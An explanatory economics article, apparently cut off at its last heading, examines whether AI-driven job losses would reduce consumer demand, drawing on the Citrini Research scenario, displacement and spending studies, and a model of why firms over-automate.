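# Whether AI-driven unemployment would shrink consumer demand, and whether firms could sell to each other instead

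## The claim and the accounts behind it

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines or software do work that people used to do for pay. Economists have argued about it since the early nineteenth century, mostly about what happens to the workers. Artificial intelligence has revived a second worry, that firms would lose customers. Wages pay for most of what households buy, so if AI systems take over most paid work, the people who lose their wages will have less to spend, and firms will need other buyers for what the machines make.

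The writer Martin Ford made this argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* and *Rise of the Robots*. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes Ford's reasoning that once full automation has spread far enough, an economy built on mass-market production must decline, because the people who rely on jobs for income "are the same individuals who buy the products produced." Ford's conclusion also depends on nobody else spending the money employers stop paying out, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

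An anecdote usually accompanies the argument. In the usual version, which is probably inaccurate, Henry Ford II shows Walter Reuther, the leader of the United Auto Workers, around a newly automated factory in the 1960s and asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. Garson O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, reported that Reuther did tell of such an exchange, but placed it in the early 1950s and described the other speaker only as a company official. The earliest trace O'Toole found comes from a conference on automation that the union held in November 1954. Time magazine, which counted the story among automation's "legends", set it in Ford's engine plant in Cleveland and also left the executive unnamed. The evidence for the exchange is therefore Reuther's own account, and Henry Ford II seems to be a later addition.

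In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), former US labor secretary Robert Reich says he put Reuther's question to people who work in AI and got no answer that satisfied him. One reply was that everyone will work shorter hours. Reich responds that a four-day week will come with four days' pay. He also complains that profits will go to ever fewer owners, which is a different worry from a shortage of buyers, though the two are easy to confuse.

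### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a post by Citrini Research, brought the worry to the stock market in February 2026. Citrini is a small investment research firm founded by James van Geelen. Alap Shah, the co-author, contributed the idea. The post is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crisis, and Citrini presents it as a scenario, not a prediction.

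The story begins in early 2026, when companies replace office staff with AI. Margins widen, share prices rise, and the firms put their record profits into more computing. People who lose good jobs take worse ones, and the influx of workers lowers pay for those already doing that work. A product manager who made $180,000 a year, for example, now drives for Uber and makes $45,000. People who still have office jobs get nervous and save more. Firms that sell to consumers lose sales, and they protect their margins by buying more AI and cutting more staff, which starts the cycle again. Citrini Research calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

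In the scenario, spending falls by a lot relative to the number of jobs lost, because the people losing them are well paid. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs and drive about 75% of discretionary spending (spending people can put off, such as holidays and restaurant meals), so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by roughly 3–4%. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters.

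In this scenario, the US economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 later that year, software companies default on their loans, and markets crash in November. In June 2028 unemployment stands at 10.2%, the S&P 500 index of large US companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and lenders have begun to question the $13 trillion in mortgages they made assuming borrowers would keep their incomes. Labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Federal tax receipts are 12% below projections, because the US government raises most of its money from people's pay, just as more people need support.

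Citrini Research's term "ghost GDP" caught on as a name for output that counts towards GDP although the money never reaches ordinary shops and households. For example, if a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota did the work that 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to do, the national accounts would record the output, but the chips wouldn't spend money on lunch and other goods as the workers did.

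Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the post may have helped cause that week's dip in the market. The blog MishTalk carried reports that IBM's stock had its worst fall in 25 years on the Monday after the post appeared, and that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dismissed the post because he thought it overstated the effect on employment.

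### Output, income and spending

Whether ghost GDP is possible depends on what GDP counts. Gross domestic product is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 30, the miller sells flour to a baker for 50, and the baker sells bread to households for 100. Sales total 180, but output is 100, because the price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour and the wheat. The 100 is also income. The farmer has 30, the miller keeps 20 after paying for the wheat, the baker keeps 50 after paying for the flour, and each divides the money between wages and profit. The same is true of all final output, so total output, total income and total spending on output are the same sum, measured at three different points.

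The sales of wheat and flour are *intermediate sales*, which are sales of inputs that another firm uses up in making its own product. An oven is not used up in baking, so statisticians count it as a final purchase under *investment*, which means spending on new buildings, machines, software and stocks of goods. Similarly, a law firm's monthly bill for an AI service is an intermediate purchase, while the data centre that runs the service is investment. Buying shares or bonds is neither. Reich opens with the figure of $3.2 trillion in AI deals during the first half of 2026, but that total includes takeovers, which only change who owns an existing firm.

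*Aggregate demand* is total spending on newly produced final goods and services. It is the sum of household consumption, investment, government purchases, and net exports (exports minus imports). Unemployment benefits and other transfers do not count as government purchases, but they add to demand when recipients spend them.

Two ratios connect this to automation. The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to wages and other pay for work, and the rest is the capital share. The *marginal propensity to consume*, or MPC, is the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption. Someone who spends $90 of an extra $100 has an MPC of 0.9.

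Finally, an economy's *potential output* is what it would produce with its workers and machines fully used. In the short-run model that Imas uses, firms employ only the workers and machines they need to meet demand, so actual output can be well below potential. Better AI raises potential output almost by definition, but its effect on actual output depends on spending. Economists broadly agree that changes in prices, wages and interest rates tend to close the gap, but disagree about how quickly and reliably.

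### An economy of 100

Imas's essay uses an example economy with an output of 100. Firms pay 60 in wages and the remaining 40 goes to owners as profit, so the labour share is 60%. Workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 20% of theirs. Households also have *baseline consumption*, which is spending that does not change with current income, such as the food people would buy out of savings or on credit if their pay stopped. Imas first sets this at 38 with no investment, and later adds investment at 15% of output. Keeping output at 100 then leaves 23 for baseline consumption.

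| Spending | Where it comes from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 90% of wages of 60 | 54 |
| Owners' consumption | 20% of profits of 40 | 8 |
| Baseline consumption | independent of current income | 23 |
| Investment | firms' purchases of new buildings, machines, software and stocks | 15 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

The example leaves out government and foreign trade. Spending comes to 54 + 8 + 23 + 15 = 100, which equals what firms produced, so they have no reason to make more or less next year. Households take in 100, consume 85 and save 15, the same amount that firms invest.

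### Where the missing wages go

The quickest reply to the idea of ghost GDP is that it cannot exist, because every dollar of output is income to someone. Brian Albrecht (2026) made this point in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* within days of the Citrini post. If a chip cluster does the work of 10,000 people, its owner collects the revenue. A fall in the labour share from 56% to 46% would be a huge shift, but the money would go to owners of capital, who would spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings would finance investment.

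One of Citrini's own examples shows that Albrecht is right about the bookkeeping, since all the money workers lose goes to someone else. A company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, $15 million becomes revenue for the AI supplier, which pays it out as wages, profits and payments to its own suppliers. The company keeps the other $15 million as profit, unless competition forces it to cut prices, in which case its customers get the money.

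Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, made a related argument from the spending side. If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports must also rise, so GDP cannot rise in a productivity boom while demand collapses. This is correct, and it rules out ghost GDP as Citrini Research defined it. But real GDP in the scenario falls for two consecutive quarters in 2027, which is consistent with the accounts.

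Albrecht also objects that the scenario has a collapse in consumption alongside a boom in investment. The two can coexist if consumption falls by more than investment rises. Citrini puts consumption at 70% of US GDP, and Citadel Securities put AI investment in February 2026 at 2% of GDP, or $650 billion. On those figures, a 3% drop in consumption would remove about as much spending as all AI investment supplies, so AI investment would have to double to make up the loss. In the scenario it barely grows, with the big cloud companies spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600–800 billion a year.

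The weak step in Albrecht's reply is the one from saving to investment. Saving is a decision not to buy something, while investing is a decision to buy a machine or a building, usually made by somebody else for other reasons. Suppose households in the economy of 100 become cautious and cut baseline consumption from 23 to 19.2, while firms go on investing 15. Spending falls to 96.2, and goods worth 3.8 go unsold. The accounts still balance, because statisticians count unsold stock as investment, but no firm wanted that stock. Firms cut production, which cuts wages and profits, which cuts consumption again. The process stops at an output of 90, where workers spend 48.6, owners spend 7.2, baseline consumption is 19.2 and investment is 15. Households set out to save more, but they end up saving 15 as before, out of a lower income.

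So income always equals spending, but sometimes because income has fallen. The identity holds whether income is 100 or 90, so it can't be used to predict which will happen. Automation could start the same process by moving income from workers, who spend 90 cents of an extra dollar, to owners, who spend 20. Whether it would depends on what else changes. Albrecht expects falling prices to limit the decline, an effect that Citrini Research left out. Citadel Securities thinks a lasting slump would require labour income to fall with no compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand, and doubts that all three would fail to compensate at once. These claims are about behaviour and policy, so they need evidence that the accounts don't contain.

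### Sales without shoppers

Another response, the *circular-economy objection* (the name is unrelated to recycling), grants that wage earners may stop buying but denies that this matters to firms, since companies already sell a great deal to each other and could sell only to each other. Douglas Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, imagines technology companies selling energy, memory and processing power to AI agents, which earn money by working for other corporations and spend it on whatever helps them work better. Ralph Mao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, describes corporations that trade mainly with each other and neither hire people nor sell to them. In a variant of the objection, firms live off investors' money.

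Neither Rushkoff nor Mao welcomes the prospect of an economy in which firms sell to each other. But if such an economy is possible, Ford's conclusion is wrong, because production could continue without a mass market. Whether it is possible depends largely on whether firms sell each other intermediate goods, such as flour, or investment goods, such as ovens. Flour is worth producing only if somebody eventually buys the bread.

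Mao's scenario is also very different from Citrini's. In Citrini's, output drops below what the economy could produce, people and machines stand idle, and the question is how deep and how long the slump will be. In Mao's, there may be no slump. Governments hand out stimulus money, consumer markets barely keep pace, and the AI-driven part of the economy grows faster, so total output rises while most people's share of it shrinks.

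Evidence on one of these outcomes can be of almost no use in judging the other. A strong recovery in GDP would answer Citrini Research but would not address Mao's fear. Imas thinks the conditions for negative growth are so extreme that it is unlikely, but warns that lost wages could greatly harm people's welfare even if the economy keeps growing. Conversely, a country that taxed the owners and sent everyone a cheque could go through a recession in which hardly anyone went without.

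## How much spending disappears when workers lose their wages

In the Citrini scenario, layoffs cut sales, and lower sales cause more layoffs. The strength of that loop depends on how many people lose pay, how much each loses, how much they cut spending, and how much other people's incomes fall as a result. Economists have measured each of these, though mostly in layoffs unrelated to AI.

### Displacement by late 2026

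The US labour market at the end of 2026 looks very different from the one in Citrini Research's scenario. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of payrolls. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. In the scenario, they reach 487,000 in 2027.

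The unemployment rate makes the job market look a little better than it is. Over the year, the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, but the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. The rate went down because people left the labour force, meaning they neither had a job nor were looking for one. Many of them are probably retired.

Few people are losing their jobs, but those who do can be out of work for a long time because hiring is weak. Employers made 5.4 million hires in September, a rate of 3.4%, and economists at the bank Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. In November, 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) shows that this share is above its pre-pandemic level for most age and education groups.

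AI may explain some of this. Researchers call an occupation "exposed" if AI systems can do many of its tasks. Unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, traced the rise to people taking longer to find work rather than losing jobs faster. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. The groups also blame slow hiring, and they name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

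The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job loss. The economists do not present the gap as proof that AI is the cause, because it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys.

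*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no such effect on unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, the months when most of them look for a first job. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching did not change the result. Yet Smith (2026), writing for the Dallas Fed in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concluded that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who can't get a junior programming job and works in a café instead is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. That graduate does earn less, though,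 which matters for spending.

Economists also disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in those where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment came through jobs rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok, who work for the asset manager Apollo, put the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. The loss is painful for each worker, at about $4,800, but totals less than 0.1% of GDP.

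A third measure is the reasons employers give for job cuts, which the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks along with the number of cuts announced. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November, down 41% on the year before (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 of them, or 21% (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The share reached 28% in November, when consumer-goods makers and insurers joined the technology firms (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). At September's pace, employers lay off about 17.6 million people in eleven months, so the cuts they attribute to AI come to less than 1% of all layoffs. The announced cuts are also plans, and some run for years (Procter & Gamble's runs to 2030). Firms may blame AI because it is more flattering than admitting to weak sales.

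On this evidence, AI has so far taken wages from few workers, but it has probably kept some young people from getting jobs. Goldman Sachs expects this to continue for another year before displacement starts to have a larger effect. One of its economists, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition.

### What a lost job costs

People who lose a stable job usually find another, but it tends to pay less, and the gap lasts. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the classic study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, used Pennsylvania administrative records from the 1970s and 1980s to track people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left when the firm was shrinking sharply. A firm that dismisses one person may have picked its worst worker, but a firm that sheds a third of its staff also lets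 good workers go, so the later losses reflect the job loss more than the people who lost the job. Five or more years after leaving, these workers were still earning about 25% less than similar workers who kept their jobs. Their pay had begun to slip about three years before they left.

Workers lose more earnings when they are laid off during periods of high unemployment. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up the earnings that men lost over the twenty years after a mass layoff, giving later years less weight. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%.

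Technology seems to be a large part of the reason. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska used the skills listed in online job adverts to measure how fast each occupation was changing. They attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. When new jobs in a person's old occupation require skills they lack, they move to a lower-paid occupation they still qualify for. Citrini's product manager who becomes a driver follows the same path, though that character's 75% pay cut is three times the average in Pennsylvania.

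These studies are about people who already had jobs. The closest evidence on a generation that firms don't hire comes from people who graduate in recessions. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), found that Canadians who did so started out earning about 9% less. The gap halved within five years and closed within ten. Those graduates recovered because the economy did, mostly by moving to better employers. It's not obvious that they could have recovered if the entry-level jobs had gone for good.

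### From lost pay to lost spending

Spending falls by less than income at first, because people have benefits, savings, and often a partner who works. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel measured this pattern month by month in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), using anonymised JPMorgan Chase bank accounts. They identified unemployed people by their benefit payments, which stop after about six months in most US states.

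Household spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% when workers lost their jobs, then by less than 1% a month while they received unemployment benefits. When the benefits ran out, spending fell by roughly another 12% within a month, to about a fifth below its level before the job loss.

That second drop surprised economists, because recipients know when their benefits will end. A household that planned ahead would cut back early and more gradually. Most did not, and Ganong and Noel concluded that many people are too focused on the present to prepare. So a wave of layoffs reduces shops' sales most about half a year later. Citrini Research's delay of two or three quarters is about right, although the bank data suggest that much of the delay its scenario attributes to savings comes from benefits.

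Danish data cover a longer period and more of the household's finances. In *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (2023), Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues combined bank and government records and found that over two years households cut spending by 30% of the income they lost. Households covered about half of the loss by drawing down cash and other easily accessible savings. In Brazil, where many laid-off workers receive a lump sum, François Gerard and Joana Naritomi found in 2021 that spending jumped by about a third when the payment arrived and later settled well below its level before the layoff.

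Spending might fall differently among well-paid office workers. They have more savings than the average household, but benefits replace much less of their pay. California, for example, has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, about 13% of a $180,000 salary. The *income replacement rate* is the fraction of lost pay that a new job, benefits or other income makes up. A household that loses a $180,000 salary can keep up its spending for a while by drawing on savings, but if the next job pays a quarter as much, it will have to cut spending by far more than the households in the bank study did.

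### The multiplier

When a displaced worker spends a dollar less, a shop, landlord or restaurant earns a dollar less, and its owners and staff then have less to spend too. The *multiplier* is the total fall in spending divided by the first cut. In the economy of 100, workers and owners together spent 62 cents of each extra dollar, so a first cut of 1 leads to a second of 0.62, a third of 0.38, and so on. These cuts add up to 1 / (1 − 0.62), or about 2.6. A cut of 3.8 in baseline consumption therefore reduced output by 10.

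Real multipliers are smaller because only part of each lost dollar carries over to the next round. Suppose a shop takes in a dollar less, and lower taxes and higher benefits absorb 30 cents of the loss. People then cut their spending by 60% of the remaining 70 cents, and 15% of that cut falls on imports. Each round is therefore 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.85, or about 0.36, of the one before, and the multiplier is about 1.6.

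The average private-sector employee in the US earns $38.10 an hour and works 34.4 hours a week, or about $68,000 a year. The table follows this wage using the 25% loss from Pennsylvania, the 30% spending response from Denmark, and the 90% of each additional dollar that workers spend in the example economy.

| What happens to the worker | Pay lost per year | Cut in own spending | Total fall in spending |
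|---|---|---|---|
| New job at 25% less, savings cushion the loss | $17,000 | $5,100 | $7,900 |
| New job at 25% less, savings gone | $17,000 | $15,300 | $23,800 |
| No new job, no benefits, savings gone | $68,000 | $61,200 | $95,200 |

The last row is a worst case, since people with no income would still eat. The gap between the rows shows that the fall in spending depends most on whether the worker finds new work. These totals also leave out the money the employer saves on wages, which could offset much of the fall if somebody spends it.

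### What happens to local businesses

The second round is easiest to see in places that depend on one industry. In *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (2005), Dan Black, Terra McKinnish and Seth Sanders found that for every ten mining jobs Appalachian coal counties lost in the 1980s, they also lost about 3.5 jobs in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops, builders and services. Firms that sold to the whole country were not affected in the same way, as you would expect if the damage came from local customers having less money.

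Enrico Moretti's *Local Multipliers* (2010) gives a much larger estimate of about 1.6 local service jobs gained for each manufacturing job a US city gained. Part of the gap between 0.35 and 1.6 may come from the kind of job. A well-paid engineer spends more at local restaurants than a miner does, and Moretti found a larger effect for skilled jobs. If the same is true when jobs are lost, losing well-paid office jobs would hurt local businesses more than past factory closures did.

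Layoffs also do damage through channels other than consumer spending. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (2020), by Christina Gathmann, Ines Helm and Uta Schönberg, found that regions around large layoffs in Germany lost many more jobs than the layoffs themselves eliminated. The losses were heaviest at firms in the same broad industry as the plant that cut staff, which suggests lost suppliers and know-how as well as lost customers.

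Robots are the closest precedent for AI. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared US commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) that were more or less exposed to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.4 percentage points relative to less exposed areas. That figure includes jobs lost outside the factories as local demand weakened. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that areas exposed to Chinese import competition lost factory jobs, and that wages also fell outside manufacturing, where firms faced no Chinese competitors. Customers there had less money, and former factory workers were competing for the remaining jobs.

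### People who keep their jobs

Layoffs can also reduce spending by people who keep their jobs. Workers who think they might be laid off have a reason to save more, which economists call *precautionary saving*. Because most people keep their jobs even in a bad recession, small changes in their behaviour add up. Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs and cut their spending by a fifth, which lowers total spending by 0.2%. If the other 99% cut theirs by just 1%, total spending falls by about another 1%, roughly five times as much.

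It is hard to measure how much people save out of fear, because cautious people choose safe jobs. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln avoided this problem in *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection* (2005) by studying German reunification. East Germans had chosen their occupations before anyone knew which would become secure civil-service posts and which would be exposed to the market. After reunification, those in risky jobs saved more. Nathaniel Hendren, in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), found that American households cut their food spending by nearly 3% before a job loss. Pay often falls before a layoff too, so worry may not explain the whole drop.

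In a low-hire, low-fire market, people are unlikely to lose their jobs but have reason to worry because finding another is hard. The New York Fed asks households how likely they would be to find a new job within three months if they lost their current one. In December 2025 the average answer was about 43%, the lowest since the survey began in 2013. The question covers the whole job market and does not mention AI. Any pullback in spending since then has not been strong enough to bring down prices. Inland News Today reported that annual inflation was 3.8% in October 2026, up from 3.6% in September.

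### From one town to a whole country

Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, or about 14.7 million people. If all of them lost their jobs in the same year, spending would fall by about 0.4% of GDP based on the first row of the table, about 1.1% based on the second, and about 4.4% based on the third. An economy growing at 2.4% a year, Goldman's forecast for 2027, could absorb either of the first two declines, but the third would be a severe recession. Displacement spread over a decade would do much less damage in any one year.

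A local estimate is a poor guide to these national figures because it can be too large or too small. A study that compares exposed towns with other towns leaves out whatever benefits every town, such as cheaper goods or a cut in interest rates, which makes the estimate too large. But a struggling town can also sell to customers elsewhere, and its laid-off workers can move to places that are hiring. Neither helps much if offices are cutting staff all over the country, so the local estimate may understate the national loss. Fear of layoffs would also spread nationwide, and a comparison between towns would miss it.

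## Why firms would automate even if it cost them customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that managers wouldn't hold back from mass layoffs even if they could see that their companies would lose customers. They assume that every manager foresees the lost sales perfectly, and conclude that each would still replace more workers than would be best for the firms as a group.

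A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker used to shop at many companies, and all of them share the lost sales. The sales lost at other companies are a *demand externality*, which the company making the layoff has no reason to count. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If Dorsey is right, Block will lose customers because of other companies' layoffs whether or not it cuts its own staff, so it may as well take the savings.

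### How much each firm automates

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks, each done by one worker at wage w. AI can do a task for c, which saves the firm s = w − c. Firms automate the easy tasks first, so integrating AI gets more expensive as they go. Once a firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs kα, where k measures how hard integration is in general.

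The workers are also customers, and they spend a fraction λ of their income on the product. A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the old pay (the income replacement rate) from a new job, benefits or other sources. Each automated task therefore reduces the market's total sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. Other customers spend a fixed amount. Firms produce as much with AI as they did with people, the price adjusts until everything sells, and the firms split the revenue equally.

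Now consider a firm that is deciding whether to automate one more task. It would save s and pay kα for the integration. The market would lose ℓ in sales, but the firm itself would lose only ℓ/N, because its rivals bear the rest. So it keeps automating until the saving no longer covers its own costs, which happens at

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could choose one rate together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at

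α = (s − ℓ) / k

The gap between these rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. The formulas apply when both rates are between 0 and 1; otherwise at least one rate is 0 or 1 (full automation).

The rivals' choices don't appear in the firm's formula, so its best rate of automation is the same whether they automate a lot or a little. Game theorists call such a choice a *dominant strategy*. Foresight doesn't help, because a manager who knows exactly how much demand the industry is about to destroy can stop only the firm's own layoffs, and most of the benefit would go to competitors.

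### Seven firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the result with seven firms and w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. AI costs 30% as much as a worker, so the saving per task, s, is 0.7. Each automated task reduces total sales by λ(1 − η)w = 0.35. This loss is split equally among the seven firms, so the firm that automates the task loses only 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, or 65%, of its tasks. The firms' joint profit would be highest if each automated 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, or 35%.

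The table shows this calculation for a firm that starts with 100 workers. The amounts are in annual salaries, and all seven firms automate at the same rate.

| | No automation | 35% (joint optimum) | 65% (what firms choose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on wages, after paying for AI | 0 | 24.5 | 45.5 |
| Integration costs | 0 | −6.1 | −21.1 |
| Lost sales | 0 | −12.3 | −22.8 |
| **Change in profit** | **0** | **+6.1** | **+1.6** |
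| Income of the original 100 workers | 100 | 75.5 | 54.5 |

At 65% automation, the firm spends so much on integrating difficult tasks, and loses so many sales to everyone's layoffs, that its profit is barely higher than if nobody had automated. Workers' income is also 28% lower than at the joint optimum. Since owners and workers both lose, the authors call this a deadweight loss rather than a transfer between them. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70% of its tasks, and the gain in profit would disappear entirely.

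Suppose the seven firms have settled on 35% automation, and one of them then goes to 65%. It raises its own profit by 4.5 salaries and costs each of the other six 1.5, or 9 in total. Once all seven have done the same, each has gained 4.5 from its own decision and lost 9 from the others' decisions, a net loss of 4.5 salaries.

The gap grows with the number of firms, and a monopolist would have no gap. David Wood and Calum Chace, who interviewed the authors on their podcast London Futurists, concluded that people who want to hold back automation might be better off with an economy full of monopolies. The model gives this idea less support than it seems to. The monopolist in the model holds back because its own workers are its customers. A monopolist whose workers don't buy its product, such as a maker of aircraft engines, could lay off its whole staff without losing any sales.

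The result also depends on η, and 0.3 is a pessimistic value. The long-run loss in the Pennsylvania study corresponds to an η of 0.75. With that value, firms would automate 68.2% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 57.5%, so the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 11. But losses are usually larger in the first years, and a country that cut office jobs everywhere at once might do worse than Pennsylvania. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, so that η was above 1, automation would add to demand. Firms would then ignore most of the benefit to others and automate too slowly.

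### When AI is easy to adopt

If integration costs nothing (k = 0), each automated task is worth the same to the firm as the last one, so it automates everything or nothing. Suppose AI costs 0.8 of a wage, which leaves a saving of 0.2, and the other values stay the same. A firm with 100 workers then faces these changes in profit, again in annual salaries:

| | The other six hold back | The other six automate |
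|---|---|---|
| The firm holds back | 0 | −30 |
| The firm automates | +15 | −15 |

Whatever the others do, the firm is 15 salaries better off if it automates. But when all seven automate, each ends up 15 salaries worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Even if the managers all met and agreed that they would all be better off not automating, each would still have the same reason to automate.

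The dilemma exists only when the saving per task is smaller than the sales lost per task (s < ℓ), which in this example means AI that costs more than 65% of a wage. At the original price of 30% of a wage, and with no integration costs, replacing all 100 workers would raise each firm's profit by 35 salaries. Replacing everyone would then be both the private choice and the joint optimum for owners, so the gap between the two would be zero. Owners therefore fall into the trap when AI is only somewhat cheaper than people or is costly to integrate. If it is very cheap and easy to use, owners win and workers lose, and the case for slowing down has to rest on concern for the workers. For this reason, the paper warns against treating the absence of a gap as good news.

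The authors say that "better" AI, meaning AI that produces more per task than a person does, makes the problem worse. A firm that adopts it takes market share from its rivals, which gives firms an extra reason to automate. When every firm does so, market shares return to where they started, but the extra automation remains. The authors call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. They add that the higher output lowers prices and lets people buy more, so they don't conclude that better AI makes society worse off overall.

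### Which policies change the incentive

A policy changes how much firms automate only if it changes something in the formula (s − ℓ/N)/k. Most of the popular proposals don't.

A *universal basic income*, which the government pays to everyone whether or not they work, raises customer spending. But a firm gains the same extra sales whether it automates 35% or 65% of its tasks, so it still chooses 65%. The payment makes people better off without slowing the layoffs. It might even speed them up if new firms can enter the market, because higher sales attract competitors and each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost demand. Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs, such as wage insurance, raise η, as does retraining if it works. Both narrow the gap, which closes only when displaced workers recover all of their old pay.

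A tax on profits would not change a firm's decision to automate, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible.

Giving workers shares in their employers slightly reduces the incentive to automate, because some of the profit comes back as workers' spending. If the workers in the seven-firm example owned 20% of their companies, firms would automate about 64.5% of tasks instead of 65%. To close the gap, workers would need a fraction 1/λ of the profits, which is 200% in this example.

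Agreements between firms to limit automation address the right problem but tend to break down. Firms that maximise their joint profit count the sales they take from each other but ignore the sales they take from everyone else. If four of the seven firms made a pact, they would cut their automation to 50%, and each would gain 2.8 salaries instead of 1.6. The three outside would stay at 65% and gain 4.6 each, so every member would rather be outside. Firms also can't observe how much of their rivals' work AI does, and punishing a rival later wouldn't easily reverse its automation. Bargaining between a company and its own workers doesn't help much either, because the losses they don't count fall on other companies.

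A tax on each automated task does work in the model. With a tax of τ per task, the firm automates a share (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the government sets τ at ℓ(1 − 1/N), the tax equals the sales that the firm's rivals lose from each task it automates. In the example, this comes to 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 per task, and firms automate 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 35% of tasks. Economists call this a *Pigouvian tax*, and the usual example is a tax on pollution. It is named after Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that governments tax activities that harm third parties.

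Whether owners would welcome the tax depends on what happens to the revenue. Each firm pays 10.5 salaries in tax. If the government returns the money as a lump sum, the firm keeps the 6.1 salaries of extra profit from the joint optimum. If none of it comes back, the firm ends up 4.4 salaries worse off than before AI. With no tax, it would be 1.6 salaries better off. Owners would therefore have to recover more than half the revenue, as refunds or as sales, to do better than with no tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend the revenue on displaced workers and retraining, which would raise η and reduce the tax needed later.

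The government would also have to know how much each firm has automated. The paper suggests using payroll records and audits of what firms buy. It acknowledges that a country acting alone might push the work abroad, and suggests international coordination or border charges like those for carbon. Setting the rate may be harder, because nobody knows yet what η will be for people displaced by AI. If η is 0.75, the correct tax is 0.11 per task, not 0.30, and if η is above 1, the correct policy is a subsidy.

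### Where the money goes

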